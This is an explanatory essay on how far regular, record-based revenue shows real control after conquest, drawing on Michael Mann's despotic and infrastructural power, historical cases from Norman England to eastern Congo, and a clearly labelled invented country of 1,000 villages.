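# Infrastructural Power and Regular Revenue as Measures of Real Control

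## When can a conqueror be said to govern?

A conqueror can take a territory by force in a day. To govern it, he must keep making decisions for the people who live there and getting them carried out, which requires officials, records and money that he usually has to assemble or borrow once the fighting stops. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power that a ruler may hold at that point. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is a state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Political scientists use a wider term, state capacity, for a state's ability to carry out its policies. A newly victorious ruler may have plenty of despotic power but very little infrastructural power, so that he can execute a nobleman in the capital without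 knowing how many people live in a valley three days' ride away.

Some conquerors never try to govern. Book and Sword's *Turning Victory into Conquest* (2023), a historian's reading list on the mechanics of conquest, treats ruling new subjects as one of several ways to make a military success last. An army can also terrorize the inhabitants into paying at intervals, or empty the land and resettle it. So a conqueror without a tax office has not always failed. But if a conqueror does claim to rule a country, it is fair to ask when the claim became true, and that date is hard to establish.

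### The dating problem

The usual date for the Norman conquest of England is 1066, but the Historical Association's *When did the Normans complete their conquest?* gives other possible dates. King Harold died at Hastings on 14 October 1066, and by nightfall William of Normandy controlled a small area on the south coast. The Witan, the council with a say in who became king, first chose somebody else. William raided his way to London and was crowned on 25 December. In January 1069, rebels at Durham massacred the earl he had chosen for Northumbria and hundreds of the earl's men, and William responded by laying waste to large parts of the North. His army took the rebel base at Ely in 1071. The survey for Domesday Book, his record of the country's wealth, took place in 1086. The decisive year in Wales was 1093, though even then the Normans did not take all of it.

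Elsewhere the dates are further apart. Spanish forces and their allies took the Aztec capital in 1521, but the last independent Maya city held out until 1697. In *Ottoman Methods of Conquest*, Inalcik (1954) found that the Ottomans conquered in two stages. The sultans first made neighbouring rulers their vassals, and later removed the local dynasties and governed directly through official registers. Albania's lords were vassals from 1385, and the oldest surviving register of the country dates from 1431–32. The true gap was shorter in places, because that register contains traces of earlier assessments, some from before 1403. Dating the start of direct government therefore depends partly on which documents survived. In Cyprus the Ottomans compiled a register immediately after the conquest.

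The events do not come in a fixed order either. England's landholders swore the Oath of Salisbury to William in 1086, the year of his survey and two decades after his coronation. *The Acta of William the Conqueror, Domesday Book, the Oath of Salisbury* (2021) links the king's concerns during the survey to the political and military difficulties he then faced, so a ruler may count his subjects because he feels insecure.

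Philosophers and lawyers have also proposed dates, for their own purposes. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) complained that the civil wars had not taught the English when a subject becomes bound to a conqueror. He thought a man became bound when, being free to submit, he consented to do so, either in words or by some other sufficient sign, such as living openly under the conqueror's protection. A prisoner in chains is "Overcome" but still an enemy. "Conquest, is not the Victory it self", Hobbes wrote; it is a right that the victor acquires through the people's submission. This test establishes when people have a duty to obey, but not whether the ruler can make them obey, since a promise can bind a villager whom no official could find. Hobbes also thought that people living among an enemy's garrisons would inevitably pay him contributions, but he distinguished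 such payments from total submission, so a man could pay without yet becoming the enemy's subject.

The 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) come closer to a test of fact. Under Article 42, an occupation extends only to territory where the hostile army's authority "has been established and can be exercised". *Occupation*, a chapter of a US Army manual, adds that an unresisted invasion becomes an occupation only once the invader has taken firm control and intends to hold the area. The Regulations also forbid an occupier to force inhabitants to swear allegiance, so an oath cannot serve as a legal marker. They do not specify how much authority the army must be able to exercise. A patrol that can arrest anyone on the main road would satisfy a loose reading of Article 42 but could not collect a charge from every household in the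 hills.

### A country of 1,000 villages

These gaps are easier to see in an invented country with 1,000 villages of about 50 households each and 40 lords who hold 25 villages apiece. All the figures below are also invented, and real conquests are less tidy.

| Year | Event | Silver coins the ruler receives that year | Households in his own lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital falls | 60,000, once | 0 |
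| 2 | The lords swear loyalty | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Lump-sum tribute begins | 40,000 | 0 |
| 10 | Clerks draw up village lists | 40,000 | 45,000 |
| 15 | Collection has become routine | 46,000 | 45,000 |
| 25 | Clerks renew the lists | 47,000 | 47,500 |

The 60,000 coins of year 1 are plunder, a one-time seizure by force, from the old king's treasury. The soldiers only had to find that one building to take them. The ruler can now issue decrees, hang his opponents inside the walls and march a column down any road. But he cannot station men in 1,000 villages, and many villagers will hear of the change of king from a pedlar.

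A year later, the 40 lords come to swear loyalty to the ruler. He now has their names, and he can punish them or summon them to war. But if one arrives with 30 horsemen and insists that his lands can support no more, the ruler has no way to show otherwise.

From year 3, each lord sends 1,000 coins annually. This is tribute, a payment that a subject community or its lord owes, usually as a fixed sum or quota. The lords raise it however they like. They keep their own authority and collect on the ruler's behalf, which historians call indirect rule. This regular income now lets the ruler plan a budget and pay a standing army. But he cannot tell whether a lord who sends 1,000 coins took 1,000 or 3,000 from his villages, and he cannot reduce the burden on a flooded village because he does not know it exists.

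The Mexica, the people who dominated the Aztec Empire, ruled much of their territory in roughly this way. According to a Macmillan textbook, they usually left the traditional elite of a conquered region in power so long as it paid. Archaeology's *Aztec Itemized Returns* describes a codex that lists what each province owed. The yearly total included 40 jaguar skins, 2,200 pots of honey and 16,000 rubber balls, and one province alone owed 128,000 textiles. Scholars have traditionally called these payments tribute, but the archaeologist Michael E. Smith objects that "Tribute is booty" and that the Aztecs were levying taxes. His chapter *The Aztec Empire* (2015) uses a standard definition of taxes as "recurrent, predictable, routinized, and based on statutory obligations". By that definition, the invented lords' 1,000 coins would nearly be a tax too.

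Smith's use of "tax" suits a study of how an empire financed itself but is too broad for judging control, because a lord can deliver the same sum on time for decades without any of the ruler's officials ever meeting a taxpayer. It is more useful to keep "tax" for a recurring charge that officials assess by rule on persons, land, goods or transactions, and to call the lord's quota "tribute", however regular it is.

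In year 10 the ruler sends clerks into the villages to write down the heads of households, their fields and their animals. The clerks produce a register, which is any official list of people, land or dues that a government uses to demand payment or service. Insofar as they count the population, they are taking a census. Their record of each piece of land, with its holder, its size and its value or tax liability, is a cadastre, which does not need maps. One register can serve several purposes. The Ottoman registers, as Inalcik describes them, determined the taxes due from individual peasants and were also the official land records that established legal claims.

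The clerks reach 900 villages, but four lords in the hills turn them back at the first bridge. From the other 36 lordships the ruler learns, as he could not have in year 9, that one lord has 2,000 households and another has 600, though both have been sending him 1,000 coins. That is half a coin per household under the first lord and about 1.7 under the second. This comparison depends on legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for the extent to which a state can identify and compare people and property from its own records. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott argues that officials without such records tended either to demand too much and provoke flight or revolt, or to fail to raise what was there. The invented ruler has been making both mistakes, demanding too much from the second lordship and too little from the first.

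Legibility also declines with distance from the capital. Scott's example is the Florentine *catasto* of 1427, an attempt to record the names, ages, residences, land and wealth of everyone in the city-state. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, where neighbours had no need of surnames and officials seldom came. A survey also tests whether a ruler has control, because his subjects may resist it. Scott considers the *catasto* a failure, largely because the Tuscans knew its purpose and were slow to cooperate. Other subjects have resisted more forcefully, and Inalcik dates the start of the Albanian mountaineers' long struggle against the Ottomans to the survey of 1431.

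The lists alone bring in no money, so in year 10 the ruler's income is still 40,000 coins and still comes from the lords. Before he can collect anything from a household, somebody has to make an assessment, which is a decision on how much a given person, plot or village owes. By year 15 his officials have set the tax at one coin per registered household. That makes 45,000 coins due, of which collectors bring in 42,000, and the four hill lords still send their 4,000 in tribute. His total income has risen by only 15 per cent since year 10, but his position has changed a great deal. He knows which villages owe the missing 3,000 coins and can send someone to ask why. He can also excuse the flooded village without consulting its lord, though in the hills he can do no more than he could in year 3.

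By then the lists are five years old and out of date. People die, marry and move away, and some rearrange their property to owe less. Scott's Cato Unbound essay describes how France taxed doors and windows, so that an assessor could judge the size of a house by walking round it, and how peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. Any ruler who keeps collecting on an old list is relying on records that no longer fully match the people and property being taxed.

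In year 25 the clerks return and register 950 villages, because two of the hill lords have given way. The other 50 remain outside the register. The inspection goes ahead without the soldiers who stormed the capital, most of whom are now old or dead. By comparing the two lists, the ruler can see which villages have grown, which have emptied and where a suspicious number of households are missing from the new list. A soldier might date this conquest to year 1, Hobbes would have looked for the moment at which each person submitted, and a tax collector would choose year 15. The ruler does not directly govern all 1,000 villages in any row of the table.

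### The claim and the main doubt

The claim to be tested is that regular revenue, assessed from the ruler's own records, is better evidence of control than victory or proclamation. The reasoning is that officials must find the same people again and get them to comply at each round of collection, which neither a battle nor a decree requires. Whether taxes make a government strong and whether taxpayers accept their ruler are separate questions.

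The words "own records" are important because a ruler can hold records whose contents others control. Scott writes in his Cato Unbound essay that an official in an unfamiliar community needs a "local tracker", an insider willing to share what he knows, and that an official with no other source of information is easy to manipulate. If the village headmen simply dictated the lists of year 10, the ruler would still have the books in his archive and the assessments would still follow a rule, but he would know only what the headmen chose to tell him.

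The main doubt about regular revenue as a measure of control is that a ruler can receive money without being able to reach the people who pay it. From year 3 to year 14 the invented ruler receives 40,000 coins every year from people he cannot name, and his treasury accounts alone would show only a modest rise in year 15. A conqueror may also take over a tax office that already works. Article 48 of the Hague Regulations, in the text of the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, requires an occupier who collects the existing taxes to follow the existing rules as far as possible and to pay the costs of administration. His revenue could be regular within a month and rest entirely on registers and clerks that the defeated government left behind. The first month's receipts would not show whether the clerks would go on working for him.

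A state's reach can also extend to people who pay it no taxes. Inalcik cites Ottoman record-books showing that the people of Konya and Kayseri were exempt from all taxes as a reward for their loyalty in the wars against Uzun Hasan, a rival ruler to the east. The sultan's officials had registered both cities, and the exemptions helped him hold them, yet a measure based only on tax receipts would place both outside the empire. The people of Akçahisar in Albania had a similar exemption in return for guarding the local fortress, until the rebel lord Skanderbeg invaded.

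## What did Michael Mann mean by despotic and infrastructural power?

Mann (1984) distinguished despotic from infrastructural power in *The autonomous power of the state*, as part of an argument about whether states have any power of their own. He objected that Marxist, liberal and functionalist theories all treated the state as a place where classes and interest groups fight out their differences. (Functionalists explain institutions by what they do for society as a whole.) A mostly German tradition treated the state as organised force instead. In both views, the people who ran a state had little independent power. Mann thought they could have a good deal of it, but he found that writers meant two different things when they called a state powerful.

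Following the sociologist Max Weber, Mann defined a state as a specialised set of central institutions and staff with authority over a bounded territory, who alone make binding rules there. Weber also required a monopoly of physical violence, but Mann was wary of this because he wanted to distinguish states from armies. He used the term "civil society" for everyone whose power is based outside the state, including economic classes, ideological movements such as churches, and military groups.

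### The Red Queen

A despotic ruler can act without "routine, institutionalised negotiation" with these groups. The emperor of China, revered as the Son of Heaven, counted as the owner of the entire country, and he could treat any person or group there as he liked. The Roman emperor's powers were also unlimited in principle, except in a few matters that nominally belonged to the Senate. Mann compares such rulers to the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and see it done at once, provided that the person is at hand. (In Lewis Carroll's books it is the Queen of Hearts who shouts this, but the comparison still works.)

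The Red Queen lacked infrastructural power, so she had trouble getting at a subject once he was out of her sight. Mann's first example of this power is the modern state's ability to assess and tax income and wealth at source without the consent of the taxpayer, his neighbours or his kin. He held that no state could do this before about 1850. A modern state also stores a great deal of information about everybody, can enforce its will almost anywhere in its territory within the day, and supports most of the population through jobs, pensions or allowances.

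The claim about 1850 depends on the words about consent. Ottoman officials were using registers to set the taxes of individual peasants four centuries earlier, but they still needed somebody in the village to tell them who lived there and what they grew. A modern tax office can learn a clerk's salary from his employer without asking anyone on his street. The word "penetrate" in Mann's definition is loose, and Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, separates three readings of the concept: the capabilities of the central state, its territorial reach and its effects on society.

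A state can have great infrastructural power even when its leaders are not free to do as they like. Mann described the capitalist democracies as despotically weak and infrastructurally strong. Their politicians answer to voters, financial backers and the law. They may dodge taxes or cling to office deviously, but they do not openly kill opponents or seize their property, and when somebody does, people call it a coup or a revolution. A state with great infrastructural power could even have no despotic power and only carry out what groups in civil society had decided.

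### Four types of state

Each kind of power can be low or high, which gives four combinations. Mann meant these as ideal types, pure cases that real states only approach.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: contemporary capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: the Akkadian, Egyptian, Assyrian, Persian and Roman states | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, in part |

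A feudal king governs mostly through means that great lords, clergy and towns agree to provide and continue to control. An imperial ruler has his own governing agents, but they can do little in the provinces without help from other powerful groups. Mann hesitated to use the word "bureaucratic" because of its bad name, but chose it because a bureaucracy organises well and cannot set its own goals. In a bureaucratic state, groups in civil society set those goals. In an authoritarian state, no group can escape the government's reach, and all significant power has to pass through its chain of command. Rival interests still exist, but they can compete only within the state, for control of it.

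In year 3, the invented ruler of 1,000 villages belongs near the imperial corner of the table, because he can hang his opponents inside the walls but depends on 40 lords for his income. By year 25 he has moved some way to the right, which means his infrastructural power has grown. His despotic power may also have changed, depending on whether he had to bargain with the lords over the new tax. Even a perfect village register would not record that bargaining, so it is evidence only of his infrastructural power.

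Mann noticed that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, and grew sharply in industrial societies, while despotic power has risen and fallen in every period. Mesopotamian city-states had non-despotic governments in the late fourth millennium BC, and some Phoenician and Greek states and the medieval republics had them later.

### Techniques that anyone can copy

Mann explained the long rise of infrastructural power by logistics. He gave four examples of the techniques involved:

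- a division of labour that the centre coordinates, as when an army that organises its infantry, cavalry and artillery separately defeats one that mixes them up
- literacy, which lets agents carry the same message across the territory and lets officials write down and store legal obligations
- coinage, weights and measures, which allow people to exchange goods under the state's guarantee of value
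- faster communication and transport, through better roads, ships and the telegraph

None of these techniques belongs to the state alone. Mann illustrated this with the history of writing. In Mesopotamia, scribes at the storehouses of city temples used the first picture-signs to record who possessed what and who owed what to the community. The script became simpler but stayed inside the bureaucracy, and it helped to support the Akkadian Empire and its successors. Around the start of the first millennium BC, alphabetic writing and parchment came into common use. Peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks led the change, so writing, which had strengthened the empires, now helped their rivals. States have also borrowed techniques from others. The Soviet state's systems of communication, surveillance and accounting resembled those that capitalist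 firms had pioneered in the West.

The best records in a conquered country may therefore belong to someone other than the conqueror, since a landlord or a temple can list households and debts as well as a royal clerk can. Detailed written accounts from a province show that someone there had the means to govern it, but the historian still has to find out who kept the accounts and whether the ruler could read them.

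### How far an army's control extends

Conquerors begin with soldiers, so it matters how much soldiers can govern. Mann argued that military power works over two ranges, one small and one very large.

Within the inner radius, an army can control everyday behaviour, for example by making people work or keeping them off the roads after dark. But this takes a great deal of organised force, and the soldiers need supply lines and a district that produces more food than its inhabitants consume. Such control is practical only close to the troops, in pockets and along the main routes. Mann thought it worked especially poorly on peasant farming, where the work is scattered over many small plots.

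The outer radius covers all the places an army could reach to punish the inhabitants. People there can keep their daily habits as long as they hand over tribute, perform rituals of submission, and send some soldiers or at least refrain from revolt. If they fail to do so, a punitive expedition may arrive, so they usually prefer to comply. Mann credits the historian Owen Lattimore with observing that this striking range has normally been far greater than the range of political control. His modern example was the Falklands War, which had ended two years before he wrote. Britain could defeat Argentina, and could do it again, but in his view it could not give the islands a political future. The example now looks weak because the islands have remained a British territory, but the general point does not depend on it.

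Under this distinction, tribute can show how far a ruler's army could strike, but not what happens within that range. When each of the 40 invented lords sends his 1,000 coins, he shows that he believes an army could come.

Drawing on historians of military supply, Mann estimated roughly how far an army could march without outside support. In the Near Eastern empires up to the time of Alexander the Great, the limit was at most about 60 to 75 miles. Alexander and the Romans may have raised it to nearly 100 miles, and it stayed there until the eighteenth century, when more productive farming in Europe allowed armies to operate over much greater distances. On these figures, an army bound for a province 250 miles away would have had to resupply three or four times under the older limit and twice under the later one.

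A ruler could cover such a distance by campaigning in more than one phase. More often, if he wanted some political control as well as a victory, he negotiated with local allies for supplies. Routine control after the main army had gone home was harder still, because he then needed those allies every day. Mann concluded that even the most pretentious despots ruled through local notables, and he called all large agrarian societies "territorially federal".

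The marching figures alone cannot support this claim. They show that an army could not go everywhere without help, but not how much help a particular ruler needed or how much his notables could demand in return. An emperor who could replace a disobedient governor within a season had a different kind of federation from one who had to accept the governor's son as his successor. Judging how much each empire's ruler depended on his notables requires evidence about appointments, inspections and accounts.

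### Where each power comes from

Mann offered two hypotheses about the origins of these powers, which he summarised as "First function, then exploitation". Infrastructural power arises when, at a given time and place, it is useful to organise something from one centre over a whole territory and civil society cannot do this itself. Despotic power arises when civil society cannot control the central organisation once it exists.

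Mann gave three conditions under which central organisation has been useful. In early societies with little trade, people from different environments brought their surplus to a central storehouse for redistribution, and the storehouse could grow into a permanent state. Wars of conquest or defence favoured a single military command. Late industrialisers such as Prussia, Japan and Russia used state finance and tariffs to catch up with their rivals. Mann argued that in each case powerful groups willingly gave the state resources but then had trouble taking them back, because a class or a church is not organised around a centre and a territory and could not do the state's job without changing its own structure. A state that serves several groups can also play one off against another.

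The loss of control is not automatic. Mann cites the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who found that primitive societies take great care to stop their war leaders from becoming permanent oppressors. Mann thought this loss of control was clearest in states that lived by conquest. Victory gives the central command new resources, and with them some independence from the groups that sent it to war. The command can then force people to work harder, which was usually the way to raise output before industry. This was feasible where labourers were concentrated, as in irrigated fields, plantations, mines and construction works. If the leading families share in the gains, they have a reason to keep the command in place, and it can later use its resources against any one of them.

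Mann's starting point fits the conquerors' own society better than it fits the people they have conquered, since a defeated village has not freely given its new ruler anything. But the village's lord may still find the ruler useful. Mann thought that people with property probably benefited most from a state's internal order, which protects them against the mass of people without any. A local landowner who needs a court to uphold his title may bring his case to the conqueror, and in doing so he hands over information and accepts a judgment. So the infrastructure of a conquered province may grow partly because some of its inhabitants want to use it, and a rise in the number of lawsuits could be as good a sign of control as a rise in receipts.

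### How the ruler's agents become his rivals

A ruler tends to lose control of what he conquers. He cannot station the army in every district, so he sends agents, and he has to give them land, offices, a share of the taxes, coin, and knowledge of writing so that they can live and do their work. These things belong to the state at first, but in time the agents treat them as their own. Mann describes the agents as continually disappearing into civil society and taking the state's resources with them. He calls the resulting property "private" in the older sense of "hidden", because the central government can no longer see it.

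Some societies collapse at this stage. In others, people keep using what the despotic state built but no longer need so strong a state. The Phoenicians and Greeks took over and improved techniques from the empires of the Near East, and Christian Europe inherited Rome's. New opportunities for central coordination then appear, and the cycle begins again. Weber had described a swing between imperial and feudal government. Mann thought the movement also had a direction, because each round left society as a whole with more techniques than before.

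The invented country shows why this matters for dating a conquest. The collectors who bring in 42,000 coins in year 15 are best placed to keep the money in year 40, because they know which households pay and the households are used to paying them. If the money stopped reaching the capital, the ruler would lose much of his power in the villages, but a traveller there would see no change as long as the villagers kept handing over the same coins. A conqueror who pays his officers in land takes this risk from the first day. Mann observed that one way feudal states arise is through victors dividing the spoils after a conquest.

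Mann was unsure whether industry had ended the cycle. He wrote that the Soviet Union could control its provincial agents in a way no earlier state could. Seven years later, it broke up along the borders of its constituent republics. The breakup suggests that the question is still open, though it doesn't prove that the old pattern had returned.

### Are the two powers independent?

Mann called the two powers "analytically autonomous", meaning that either can vary without the other. His main evidence is European history. In the twelfth century, by his estimate, even the strongest European state absorbed less than 2 per cent of what its society produced. It could call out 10,000 to 20,000 men at most, sometimes for only 30 days, and it could not tax regularly. From the thirteenth century onward, warfare came to require a steady supply of men and money, while merchants and property owners wanted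 protection abroad and more elaborate law at home. States acquired regular taxation, permanent officials and a monopoly of making law, which enormously increased their infrastructural power. Some monarchs tried to become absolute, but Mann argued that they failed in the long run, and despotic power stayed low, because the same growth had strengthened the property owners.

The pattern is less clear over shorter periods. Schroeder's *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann's sociology summarises the account Mann gave in his later books. Between the Reformation and the Napoleonic Wars, preparation for war centralised European states, increasing both their despotic power and their reach into society. The two powers therefore rose together for more than two centuries, and they separated only in the nineteenth century. Schroeder describes despotic power as power "over" society and infrastructural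 power as power "through" it, and he notes that the links that carried the state's orders also let people put pressure on the state. As officials dealt with more of people's affairs, organised groups gained more ways to influence officials.

Greater reach can also make despotism easier. Mann thought that a state which makes more binding rules is more likely to gain despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, even in a democracy where it is weak against dominant groups. *State Power and Staying Power*, an article on why authoritarian regimes last, argues that a state apparatus sustains them by coercing rivals, extracting revenue, registering citizens and cultivating dependence. Revenue and registration are also the usual signs of infrastructural power. A ruler can use a full list of households to find dissidents as readily as taxpayers. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018),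 which deals with the United States, similarly warns that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, above all in wartime, though it also stresses that such power is reciprocal.

Despotic power may in turn weaken infrastructural power. Mann suggested that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural penetration in exchange for their despotic powers, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is plausible because people who have had a say in a policy have more reason to help carry it out. But Mann made the comparison in a parenthesis, without figures, and three countries fighting very different wars are weak evidence for a general rule.

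Nigeria under military rule is another case. *The tension between despotic and infrastructural power* (Lucas 1998), which Mann cited in *Infrastructural Power Revisited* (2008), covers the country's soldiers and politicians from 1985 to 1993. General Ibrahim Babangida took power in a palace coup in August 1985. His government became more repressive, according to *Babangida & The Military in Nigeria*, but repression did not silence groups outside the government. The country held a presidential election in June 1993, but Babangida and his supporters in the armed forces annulled it, along with the decrees under which it was held (Othman and Williams 2014). He had to leave the presidency less than eleven weeks after the vote, and another general, Sani Abacha, took over in November.

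Babangida cancelled a national election without negotiation, a nearly pure act of despotic power, but he could not keep the office that the cancellation was meant to protect. *Babangida & The Military in Nigeria* attributes his failure to become a permanent dictator to the strength of civil society and to splits between political and professional soldiers. The case shows that a ruler can issue a drastic order and still be unable to control what follows. It is weaker evidence about infrastructural power itself, because none of these events shows whether an official could find or tax a household in a given village. Some of the resistance also came from inside the army on which the regime depended.

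The Nigerian case also exposes an ambiguity in Mann's definition of despotic power. He defined it as the range of actions that an elite is "empowered" to take, which sounds like permission, but he also said that one could measure it by the Red Queen's ability to have her whim gratified. If despotic power is permission, it is easy to separate from infrastructural power, because a ruler could have unlimited permission to act without any means of enforcing orders outside the palace. If it is the ability to get things done, it always requires some reach, even if only enough to carry out an execution nearby. A conqueror's proclamations are evidence of the permission he claims. The evidence of what he could get done is what happened where he was not present, and there the two powers are much harder to tell apart.

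Scholars are still revising the concept. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), published in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, calls it influential but says it "requires reevaluation". In 1984, Mann had argued that when a state loses control of its resources, they spread into civil society and across its borders. He wondered whether the rise of multinational corporations meant that this was already happening to capitalist states.

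## Why would regular revenue show control when plunder does not?

A soldier who plunders a village learns what he needs to know once he arrives. He can see the sheep, and he doesn't care who owns them or whether there will be any next spring. A tax collector has to come back to the same people every year, and most of the work happens before and after anybody pays.

### The chain of collection

Suppose the ruler of 1,000 villages wants two coins a year from a farmer at the far end of the country. His officials first need a list of households to find the farmer, and someone who can match the list to the people who live there. To assess him, they need to know how much he grows and work out what he owes under the ruler's tax rules. They then have to demand the money by telling him the amount and the deadline, and convince him that the ruler sent them. To collect it, they need a person or an office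 within reach of the village, enough coins in circulation (or a barn, if he pays in grain) and a penalty they can impose if he refuses.

At that point the two coins are still in the village. The collector has to send them to the capital, and the ruler needs receipts, accounts or inspectors to make sure he does. If the farmer has paid only one coin, a clerk has to record that he still owes the other. A year later the officials have to correct the list and repeat the process. A plunderer can skip every step except taking the money. A ruler who lives on tribute goes through the steps, but only with his lords.

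The losses at each step multiply. Suppose the ruler replaces his flat charge of one coin with a tenth of each household's output, and the change goes badly. Each of the 50,000 households produces goods worth 20 coins a year, so he should receive 100,000 coins.

| Step | What the officials achieve | Coins remaining | Coins lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | They list 80% of households | 80,000 | 20,000 |
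| Assess | They record 75% of those households' output | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Collect | They bring in 70% of the assessment | 42,000 | 18,000 |
| Pass up | They keep 20% and send on 80% | 33,600 | 8,400 |

The treasury's share is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 33.6 per cent of the nominal due, although none of the four figures looks disastrous by itself. Even if the officials achieved 90 per cent at every step, the ruler would receive only 65.6 per cent. The 33.6 per cent figure is correct only if the unlisted households are as productive as the others. If the unlisted fifth includes the big landowners and produces two fifths of the country's output, the treasury's share falls to 25.2 per cent.

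The ruler cannot see this table. He knows from his books that he demanded 60,000 coins and received 33,600. The 40,000 he lost through unlisted households and hidden output do not appear in the books, and he cannot tell how much of the other 26,400 the farmers failed to pay and how much his collectors stole.

### Telling a tax from a lump sum

Now suppose ten great lords divide the same country, with 100 villages each, and every autumn each lord sends the ruler 3,360 coins. The treasury again receives 33,600 coins, just as regularly, but the ruler need not know the name of a single village. A historian who found only the yearly totals could not tell the two arrangements apart. He would also have to look at what happened when something changed.

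A flood is useful for this purpose. If it destroys the harvest in 50 of the 1,000 villages, the tax on output should fall by about 5 per cent, or 1,680 coins, and the accounts should show the whole fall in those 50 villages. The ten lords would probably send the same sum as before. When payments follow changes in the tax base, somebody is still observing the base. (The right base depends on the tax. A flat charge per household should follow the number of households and ignore the harvest.)

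The ruler can also create a change himself, for example by halving the rate in one village that has taken in refugees, and then check whether the households there pay half. If he asks a lord to spare the village, the lord can agree and still collect the full amount.

Another change comes when the army leaves for a long campaign. If receipts collapse within a season, people were paying because soldiers were nearby. If receipts continue, the reason is less clear, because a lord may pay out of fear that a distant ruler will send an expedition, as in the outer of Mann's two radii. Payment of small household debts is better evidence than payment of a lord's quota, since no ruler would send an expedition to recover so small a sum.

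The names of people in arrears may be the most informative record. The ruler can send an inspector to 20 of the supposed debtors and ask to see their receipts. If 15 of them can prove that they paid, the collector has their money. Checks like this let the ruler begin to separate the 18,000 coins that farmers withheld from the 8,400 that officials stole. He can't do this when a lord falls short, because the only name on the list is the lord's.

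A well-organised lord could pass all of these tests in his own villages. He would then be the one governing the villagers, and the ruler would have control over the lord at most.

### Why would a ruler stop plundering?

In 1993, the economist Mancur Olson offered a well-known explanation of why armed men who could take everything might go to the trouble of taxing people regularly instead. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it, but a stationary bandit holds a territory and expects to keep it. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, restates the argument in economic terms. Because the stationary bandit has a stable monopoly of violence, people can believe his promise to take only a certain share. And because he takes a share of what they produce, he gains by protecting them from other thieves.

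Whether a bandit plunders a village or taxes it depends on how long he expects to stay. Suppose the village has 100 sacks of grain, including its seed. If he takes all of it, he gets 100 sacks once. If he takes 30 a year, he has 90 after three harvests and 120 after four, so he should tax the village only if he expects to hold it for at least four years.

Events in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo fit this reasoning. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues studied a military operation that left rebels unable to keep taxing certain villages. The rebels began plundering the same people instead. An earlier version of the work, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft if and only if they are secure in their ability to steal over a long period.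 One operation is weak evidence for so strict a rule. But it separates force from control unusually well, because the rebels could still hurt the villagers and had lost only the ability to return regularly for payment. They may even have taken more than usual in the year they switched to plunder.

Olson's theory explains why a ruler would want regular revenue, but not why he would need to learn the farmers' names. He could leave the lords in place and take a fixed sum from each.

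### Why do people pay?

No tax office can collect every payment by force. The hypothetical ruler's officials can visit 3,000 debtors one by one, but if 30,000 households refused together, he would need the army again.

The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), called the usual situation "quasi-voluntary compliance". People choose to pay, but they know that the state will punish them if it catches them evading. In her account, they keep paying as long as they believe that the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain and that their neighbours are paying too. A ruler can therefore raise more by settling disputes fairly or publicly catching a few evaders than by adding collectors.

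Good tax receipts are weak evidence that taxpayers are content. A farmer who pays on time with no soldier in sight may approve of the ruler or may simply expect a fine for not paying, and the treasury would record the same payment in either case.

### Crops that are easy to seize

How much a ruler can collect also depends on what his subjects grow. Grain contributes to legibility, in James Scott's sense, because it ripens in a known season and then sits in a store, where an official can measure it. Scott wrote in 2017 that virtually all classical states lived on grain and that there is no record of a state that lived on cassava, yams or sweet potatoes.

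Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) quote this remark in *The Origin of the State* and build a theory on it. Farmers have to store grain to eat all year, and grain keeps well and is rich in energy for its weight, so a tax collector can take some of it to a distant capital. People can dig up cassava in any month, but it rots soon afterwards, so a tax collector seldom finds much to seize and has no good way to move it.

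Mayshar and colleagues argue that taxation can create the surplus that feeds an elite, whereas the usual explanation of the first states is that farming produced the surplus first. If farmers eat everything they grow and collectors start to confiscate part of the stored grain, the population falls. Each remaining farmer then has more land and produces more, so the smaller population eventually grows more food than it eats, and this surplus supports the collectors.

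Mayshar and colleagues tested the theory on records of 1,248 pre-industrial societies, using a five-level scale of political hierarchy that runs from no authority above the local community to large states. Because a strong ruler might make people plant grain, they estimated the effect of growing grain using how many more calories it would yield than roots and tubers in the local climate, rather than the crops people had actually chosen. In their main estimate, reliance on grain raised a society by more than one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. The productivity of the land made no clear difference once they allowed for grain's calorie advantage.

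The evidence on taxation itself is much weaker. It covers only 56 societies, which the authors scored from 0 (no evidence of taxes or tribute) to 2 (regular or burdensome taxes). Growing grain was associated with a score about one point higher, and the average score was 1.09. When they compared the tax burden directly with the climate's advantage for grain and allowed for differences between continents, the link was no longer statistically significant. They advise caution about these results and accept that grain might encourage the growth of states in other ways, such as through trade or shared storage.

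If grain is easier to tax than cassava, a ruler whose subjects live on grain may collect far more than an equally capable ruler whose subjects live on cassava. The difference in their revenue would then partly reflect the crops. Stored grain is also easy for bandits to take, and only the record of collection can show whether it was taxed or plundered.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Sánchez de la Sierra's study shows taxation starting in places where the central government had lost control. Ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mines in eastern Congo from 1995 to 2013. In each village they spent a week training local elders and people from the mining trade to compile a history, interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households, and compared the accounts.

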